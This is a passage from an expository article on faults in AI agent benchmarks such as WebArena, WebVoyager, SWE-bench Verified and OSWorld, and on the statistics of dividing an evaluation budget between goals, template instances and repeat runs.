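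Using a language model as a judge didn't solve the problem. The GPT-4o judge overestimated all four models on WebArena and also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o. None of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested had a precision above 70%, so experts considered at least 30% of the runs each judge passed to be failures. These judges had to assess a whole run from the goal and a record of the agent's actions. The judges in *Surfer 2* had the easier task of comparing answers, which text matching had done before, so they may well be more accurate.

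The checkers missed 44% of successes in this study but at most 25% in the review of WebArena-Lite. Liu and colleagues' earlier repairs probably explain part of the difference. Lù and colleagues also sampled similar numbers of tasks for each combination of website and checker type, which gives rare types more weight than they have in WebArena.

### Operator at 87% and at 68.6%

The largest gap between a published score and a later one is on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon and Google Flights. OpenAI reported that its browser agent Operator succeeded on 87% of the tasks. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) measured Operator's success rate at 68.6% on a revised version of the benchmark. Several of them work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing web agent.

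Two annotators independently audited each of the original tasks. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024, and many of these dates had passed. Some goals were ambiguous. One used the word "book" when its author wanted the agent only to find a hotel. About 15% of the tasks hardly needed a web agent. For example, a language model could probably give the men's 100-metre world record without browsing.

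The revised benchmark has 535 tasks. The revision changed much more than the wording, so the 18-point drop does not measure how much faulty tasks had inflated OpenAI's score.

| Change | Likely effect on Operator's score |
|---|---|
| Clearer goals, such as "find" instead of "book" | Higher |
| Dates that move with the day of the test | Higher, unless OpenAI had already updated or removed the old ones |
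| Success only on the named website | Lower, because the agent can't switch to another site |
| Easy tasks removed and harder ones added | Lower |
| Human help with CAPTCHAs, and retries after outages | Higher, unless OpenAI allowed the same |
| Websites and possibly Operator itself changed between tests | Unknown |

The easy 15% of tasks contributed at most about 15 points to Operator's 87%. If Operator had solved all of them and then failed every replacement, it would still have scored 72%, so on these assumptions, replacing the easy tasks can't explain the whole drop. This estimate is shaky, though, because OpenAI removed an unknown number of tasks before its own test and didn't publish how it judged success.

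Akkil and colleagues tested Operator only on the revised set of tasks. To separate the effect of the tasks from other effects, they would have needed to run the same version of Operator on both sets, under the same rules and in the same week. Their annotators agreed on 95.9% of judgements, so the new score is probably a fair measure of how Operator did under the new conditions. Scores ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com, so the overall score also depends on which sites are included.

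Choosing which tasks to leave out can also change a ranking. Browser Use's developers reported a score of 89% after removing 55 tasks they considered impossible, and Skyvern 2.0's developers reported 85.8% after removing eight. Akkil and colleagues found that many of the 55 were merely difficult. If every removed task counted as a failure, Browser Use would score about 81% and Skyvern about 85%. That calculation unfairly penalizes the agents for tasks that really were impossible. Skyvern's developers had also made some of the remaining tasks easier. In one, they lowered the required rating for a recipe from five stars to at least 4.5.

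Browser Use's developers rechecked only runs that their automatic judge had marked as failed or uncertain, so their review, like the WebArena-Lite review, could only raise the score.

### SWE-bench and OSWorld

Benchmarks whose tasks each have their own goal also have many faults. SWE-bench's problem reports come from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code, and must change the code to pass a set of tests. These tests came with the original programmer's fix, so they may check for things that aren't in the report.

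In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three reviewing each problem independently. OpenAI then published 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified. The other 1,199 are not necessarily all faulty, because a curated set may also leave out sound problems.

OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500. Its model o3 had failed to solve these problems consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they found. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. That is 82 problems:

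- In 49, the tests were too narrow and demanded details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the report didn't mention.
- In 26, the tests were too wide. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.
- Seven had other faults.

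The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, which are more likely to be faulty than the rest. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set, and this is a minimum because nobody re-examined the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. Those problems can't be impossible, but their tests may accept incorrect code.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

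For OSWorld-Verified, a team of about ten people spent roughly two months working on the reported problems. They mainly changed the checkers, to keep new scores as close as possible to the old ones. Some tasks had broken because websites changed. For example, Speedtest.net no longer offered the file that one task required the agent to download.

In other cases, the authors had overlooked a valid solution. One task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which are separated by a blank line. An agent could reasonably change the spacing of the blank line or leave it alone. The authors had also marked a request to change the background in a code editor as impossible, but an agent could do it by installing an extension.

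Many of the reports came from organisations that develop agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. Developers have reason to investigate when an agent fails a task it seems to have completed, but much less reason to investigate a success. They therefore probably report more checkers that are too strict than too lenient. XLANG Lab notes that some users modify tasks in their own tests to get higher scores and don't report the problem.

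The best agent scored 60.76% on the repaired benchmark. Both the agents and the tasks had changed, so comparing this score with older ones doesn't show how much of the difference came from the repairs.

### Which kind of task has fewer faults

None of these audits shows whether template-generated or separately written tasks have fewer faults, because they examined different things.

| Audit | Origin of the tasks | What the auditors counted | Result |
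|---|---|---|---|
| *Surfer 2* | Templates | Tasks with wrong labels | 71, or 8.7% of WebArena's 812 |
| Liu and colleagues | Templates, one instance each | Tasks with wrong answers, unsuitable comparisons or other faults | 30 to 39 of 165, or 18% to 24% |
| OpenAI | Real software reports | Faulty problems among those that o3 often failed | 82 of 138, or 59.4% |
| XLANG Lab | Written by annotators | Reported problems, possibly several per task | About 300 |

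Even for the same benchmark, the rate depends heavily on the definition. Liu and colleagues' rate for WebArena-Lite seems to be more than twice the rate in *Surfer 2*. If only the 13 tasks with a changed reference answer count, however, their rate is 7.9%, close to the 8.7% in *Surfer 2*. The two teams may have found much the same problems and counted them differently.

Ishmam and Marino report that TimeWarp's checkers agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge 99.87% of the time, measured on runs the team collected to train its agents. This agreement doesn't establish a low fault rate, because both methods are automatic and could make the same mistake if a goal or reference answer were wrong.

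A fair comparison would need the same reviewers to apply the same definition of a faulty task to random samples of both kinds of task. They would have to review successes as well as failures. For template-generated tasks, they should count faulty templates and faulty instances separately.

### Faults near the top of the scale

When the best WebArena agent solved 14.41% of the tasks, a few dozen wrong labels hardly mattered. Steel.dev's public leaderboard now lists a top score of 74.3%.

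If the original labels would fail a correct agent on all 71 tasks that *Surfer 2* corrected, those tasks would account for about a tenth of the failures of the early agent, which failed 85.6% of all tasks. They would account for about a third of the failures of an agent that scores 74.3% with the original labels. A developer studying that second agent's failures could waste a lot of time on mistakes it didn't make.

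Faults also make real progress look smaller. Let f be the share of tasks that no correct agent can pass, and q the agent's success rate on the others. The agent's score is (1 − f) × q. With f at 8.7%, an agent that improves from 80% to 90% on the sound tasks halves its failures there, but its overall score rises from 73% to 82%, so its recorded failures fall by only about a third.

SWE-bench Verified is an extreme case. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible to solve, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. A model with that score fails about 96 problems. If these included all 82 faulty ones, faults in the benchmark would cause 86% of its failures.

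GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. Once the only unsolved problems are faulty ones, having seen the answers may raise a model's score more than being better at programming.

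### What an audit cannot repair

OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Correcting the tests after an audit would make the scoring fairer, but it wouldn't remove the solutions the models have memorized.

Audits don't make near-copies more informative. *WebArena Verified* keeps all 812 tasks, so the original templates still supply several instances each. Repairing the checkers can make this redundancy easier to see. A checker that makes random mistakes will sometimes pass one instance of a template and fail another even though the agent did equally well on both, so the instances look less alike than they are.

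The effect can be substantial. In the earlier example, an agent truly solved 60% of the tasks, and the checker passed 90% of its successes and 5% of its failures. If those errors are independent, a true intraclass correlation of 0.43 would appear as about 0.30. (If several instances share the same fault, the error can go the other way and make them look more alike.)

An audit also doesn't add kinds of work that the builders left out, and the way auditors select tasks can narrow the benchmark further. WebArena-Lite has no tasks that span several websites, so an agent that is poor at combining information from different sites would lose no points for it. The 258-task hard subset keeps all 48 multi-site tasks but drops every task that uses only the map site, so an agent that is poor with maps would lose few points there.

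## How to divide a budget between new goals, variants and repeat runs

Auditors can repair the tasks in a benchmark, but covering new kinds of work requires new goals. Money spent on new goals could instead pay for more instances of existing goals or more runs of each task. Hand-written and template-generated benchmarks differ in how many instances they have per goal. A hand-written set has one, WorkBench has ten and WorkArena has about 600.

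### How many instances per goal

Suppose each new goal costs C, which covers thinking of it, learning the website and designing a checker. Each instance costs a further c for choosing the slot values, checking the result and running the agent. With k goals and m instances of each, the benchmark costs k(C + mc).

The design effect gives the variance of the success rate, which can also be written as

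variance = (σ²/k) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

A budget of B pays for k = B/(C + mc) goals. Putting this into the variance and multiplying out gives

variance = (σ²/B) × [Cρ + c(1 − ρ) + mcρ + C(1 − ρ)/m].

Only the last two terms depend on m. The term mcρ grows with m, because money spent on instances leaves less for goals, while C(1 − ρ)/m shrinks. The product of the two terms is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

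m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a new goal costs ten times as much as an instance and ρ is 0.36, the rough estimate for WorkBench, then m is 4.2, or about four instances per goal. If ρ is 0.9, close to the doubtful figure reported for DiagnosticIQ, then m is 1.05, or about one. (The recalculated value for DiagnosticIQ, 0.2, gives about six.)

Small departures from the best number of instances per goal increase the standard error only slightly. With ρ at 0.36, using ten instances per goal instead of four raises it by only 8% for the same budget, and using one raises it by 23%. Statisticians have suggested the same formula for medical trials that recruit patients in clusters. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* compares the formula with a worked example in which each patient costs 60 and each measurement 10. The trial costs 12,180 with one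 measurement per patient, 8,640 with three and 8,400 with four, and the formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per patient.

For the same budget, one instance per goal gives a more precise average than two if C/c is below 2ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 1.1 for a ρ of 0.36 and 18 for a ρ of 0.9. So if instances are only moderately alike, a builder who wants a precise average should give every task its own goal only if a new goal costs hardly more than another instance.

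Instances of some templates do produce very similar results. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic and scored a small mathematics model on them. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten instances each. Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.74. At that value, the formula gives two instances per goal for a cost ratio of ten. On SWE-bench, tasks from the same software project had a ρ of only about 0.04.

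The simple design effect predicted that the standard deviation would be 2.8 times as large with ten templates as with 100, but on held-out questions it was 3.5 times as large. The sets with 100 templates included a large share of the available templates, so they varied less than samples from an unlimited population would. Once Qiu allowed for this, the prediction was almost exact.

The cost ratio can be as uncertain as ρ. Liang and colleagues report that each accepted STAGE-Claw task cost $35 to $40 to build. A run cost from $0.17 with MiniMax-M2.7 to $6.55 with Claude Opus 4.7. If another instance of a task cost only its run, and ρ were 0.36, the best number of instances per task would be about 20 for someone testing only MiniMax and three for someone testing only Claude.

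Running all 11 of their models once costs about $18 per task, which lowers the number to two. If the builder of a popular benchmark also counts what its many users pay for runs, the best split shifts towards more goals and fewer instances.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the goals as a sample from a wider population. If a company cares only about a fixed list of 30 jobs, it has no more goals to add once the benchmark covers them, so it can spend the rest of the budget on instances and runs.

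It also assumes that every goal has the same number of instances. But a question about customers may have thousands of possible slot values, while a request to change the shop's name may have very few. If the goals with many possible values are also easier, the builder has to decide whether to represent all goals equally or all possible instances equally. *Optimal two-stage sampling for mean estimation in multilevel populations* (2021) compares sampling methods for populations in which the size of a cluster (here, a goal's set of instances) is related to the result.

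Finally, the aim is a precise overall success rate. To compare two agents, a builder should use the ρ of their differences instead.

Measuring consistency requires more than one instance per goal. If there are many goals, two instances of each are enough to estimate roughly how much results vary within a goal. Showing that an agent is dependable on one particular goal takes many more. If an agent fails one instance in ten, a tester needs 29 instances for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

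### What repeat runs add

So far, the variation within a goal has included the luck of each run. To separate the two, let r be the number of runs per instance. The variance then has three parts:

variance = σ²(goals)/k + σ²(instances)/(km) + σ²(runs)/(kmr).

Increasing r, the number of repeat runs, shrinks only the last part of the variance. The first two parts remain even with unlimited runs. With unlimited instances as well, σ²(goals)/k remains, and only adding goals can reduce it.

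Suppose that an agent solves half of all tasks and that goals account for 36% of the variance, instances for 40% and runs for 24%. The table shows three ways to use 250 runs, leaving out the work of writing the tasks.

| How the 250 runs are used | Standard error | Limit with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 goals, one instance each, five runs | 6.4 points | 6.2 points with unlimited runs |
| 50 goals, five instances each, one run | 4.9 points | 4.2 points with unlimited instances |
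| 250 goals, one instance each, one run | 3.2 points | Not applicable |

*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) tested a version of this choice with agents that search the web before answering questions. It compared two search methods under three designs, each using about 34 million tokens. The standard error of the difference between the methods was 1.03 points with 446 questions, two searches per question and one answer per search. It rose to 1.18 points with 298 questions and three searches each, and to 1.54 points with 174 questions, two searches each and five answers per search.

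The questions came from existing datasets, so a new one cost nothing to write. The design with the most questions also sent more than twice as many search requests as the design with five answers. Ning and colleagues could not establish which of the two designs was more cost-efficient.

Repeat runs are more worthwhile when new problems are expensive, but their benefit is still limited. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

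The study's formula for the best number of runs per problem has the same form as the one for instances per goal. For a typical model in the study, repeat runs become worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs are best when it costs roughly 70 to 90 times as much. These figures come from short programs written at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. An agent that takes dozens of actions may vary more from run to run.

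Repeat runs can help more when many tasks are of medium difficulty. In an example by Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero as a substitute for repeat runs. In a true-or-false version of the example, doing so means the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, which raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single run was already 1/4, so it does not fall, and repeat runs can no longer reduce it. In the experiment by Ning and colleagues, which fits this argument, setting the temperature to zero cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4% but hardly changed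 the standard error of the comparison.

Variants and repeat runs are more worth adding when a tester has run out of new goals. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a fixed number of model calls between questions, wordings and repeats on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so adding questions took priority. Once all the test's questions were in use, averaging over several wordings eventually halved the error.

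### Whether models make new goals cheap

If language models could write goals for almost nothing, C would fall and the case for templates would weaken. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process, with no person writing or checking anything. One agent plans a task and a second builds a small website for it. A third repairs the site and adds distractions such as pop-ups and cookie notices, and a fourth carries out the stored solution in a browser. Of the 1,260 tasks produced, 934 (74.1%) passed this final step. In a smaller test without the steps that revise the plan and repair the site, only 51.4% passed, so a usable goal costs more than a single draft.

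The validating agent has read the solution, so the final step shows that the stored answer can be reached, but not that an agent with only the instruction would reach it.

In one task, a user wants to book a wedding venue on a date when prices are moderate and the white roses are in bloom. The booking form garbled the date the validating agent entered, and the total came to $7,920. The agent noticed the error partly because it already had the correct total, $11,440. It also entered a contact name and email address that don't appear in the user's planned request, whereas a careful agent might stop and ask for them.

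Yuan and colleagues tested 14 model configurations on 934 tasks, 107 of which no configuration solved. They regard these 107 as the hardest part of the benchmark, which is plausible for the 69 at the highest difficulty level. But 15 are at the easiest level, where an average of 10.4 configurations solved each task. Those 15 may well be faulty, so a human review could start with them.

The variety of the tasks is also uncertain. The system made 60 drafts for each of 21 combinations of subject and difficulty, using a high temperature to encourage different ideas, but a model asked 60 times for a difficult shopping task may still reuse a few scenarios. The experiments compare models by subject and difficulty, but they don't measure how well success on one task predicts success on another. If the tasks in each combination had a ρ of just 0.1, all 934 would give about as much information as 175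 unrelated tasks.

An estimate of ρ would have to account for difficulty, since the builders deliberately fixed the mix of difficulty levels. Qiu found a ρ of 0.40 when grouping problems from a mathematics test by subject and level. But when every sample had the same mix of subjects and levels, treating the problems as unrelated no longer made the margins of error too narrow.

Checking tasks could easily become the main cost. Human reviewers rejected six of the 46 STAGE-Claw tasks that had passed an automatic checker. If two people each spent half an hour reviewing a task at $40 an hour, the review would cost $40, as much as Liang and colleagues spent building a task. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person 1.6 hours, so having two people complete it would cost about $128 at the same rate.

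If people must check each goal and instance with equal care, another instance may cost almost as much as another goal, and separate goals become the better choice. If a program can check the instances, c falls and the best number of instances rises. For example, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, rewrote the code of software projects without changing what it does, such as by renaming variables. The original tests could then check each variant before an agent attempted it.

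### Three designs for one budget

Suppose again that a goal costs 10 units and an instance costs 1, and that the builder has 1,100 units. The agent solves half of all tasks, and the score is an average over goals.

| | All separate goals | Few templates, many instances | Many goals, extra instances for some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 100 | 20 | 82 |
| Tasks | 100 | 900, or 45 per goal | 280: ten for each of 22 goals, one for each of the others |
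| Standard error if ρ = 0.36 | 5.0 points | 6.8 points | 5.1 points |
| Standard error if ρ = 0.74 | 5.0 points | 9.7 points | 5.3 points |
| Consistency | Not measurable | Detailed, for 20 goals | Moderately detailed, for 22 goals |
| Goals to check by hand | 100 | 20 | 82 |
| Further instances to check | 0 | 880 | 198 |
| Share of the score that one faulty goal affects | 1% | 5% | 1.2% |

The formula suggests that 78 goals with four instances each would be more precise than any of these designs when ρ is 0.36, with a standard error of 4.1 points. When ρ is 0.74, this advantage disappears and the standard error rises to 5.1 points.

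The mixed design is almost as precise as using separate goals, and it can also measure consistency. With 45 instances of a goal, a tester can estimate an agent's success rate on that goal much more accurately than with ten. But in either case, the share of goals that the agent handles dependably is estimated from about 20 goals, so its standard error can be as large as 11 points. The larger number of instances is better for certifying a particular job, but ten are probably enough for a general benchmark.

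The builder should choose the 22 goals at random, or at least before seeing any results. Adding instances only for goals that agents often fail would make agents look less consistent than they are. The average should give each goal equal weight. If every task counted equally, the 22 goals would make up 79% of the score, and the standard error at a ρ of 0.36 would rise from 5.1 to 5.6 points.

Mahmud and colleagues did something close to the subset part of this design. They made variants of 54 of the 1,231 tasks in two software benchmarks, then ran agents repeatedly on the originals and the variants to separate the effect of the changes from chance. Success rates fell by up to 6.7 percentage points on the variants, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. A few tasks accounted for most of the effect, so a different choice of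 54 might have given a noticeably different figure.

### What the benchmark should publish

Every task should have an identifier for its template or original goal, even when most goals have only one instance, and codes for its website and author. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions. For the mixed design, this would be "280 tasks from 82 goals".

Builders should report the average by goal as the main score, with its clustered standard error. They should separately report consistency for the goals with several instances, and state how many instances each goal has.

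They should also publish the result of every run on every task. Other researchers can then compare two agents task by task, estimate ρ and plan the next test. Qiu used public SWE-bench results to predict how much less precise a typical new system's scores would be if its 40 test tasks came from only two projects. Results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful for this prediction as results from ten. Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem to separate variation between problems from variation between runs.

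Old results are especially useful when a test has few templates. For Qiu's sets of ten templates with ten instances, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised that share to 85%, which was still too low because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates vary. Widening the ordinary intervals with a ρ estimated from other questions raised the share to 93%.
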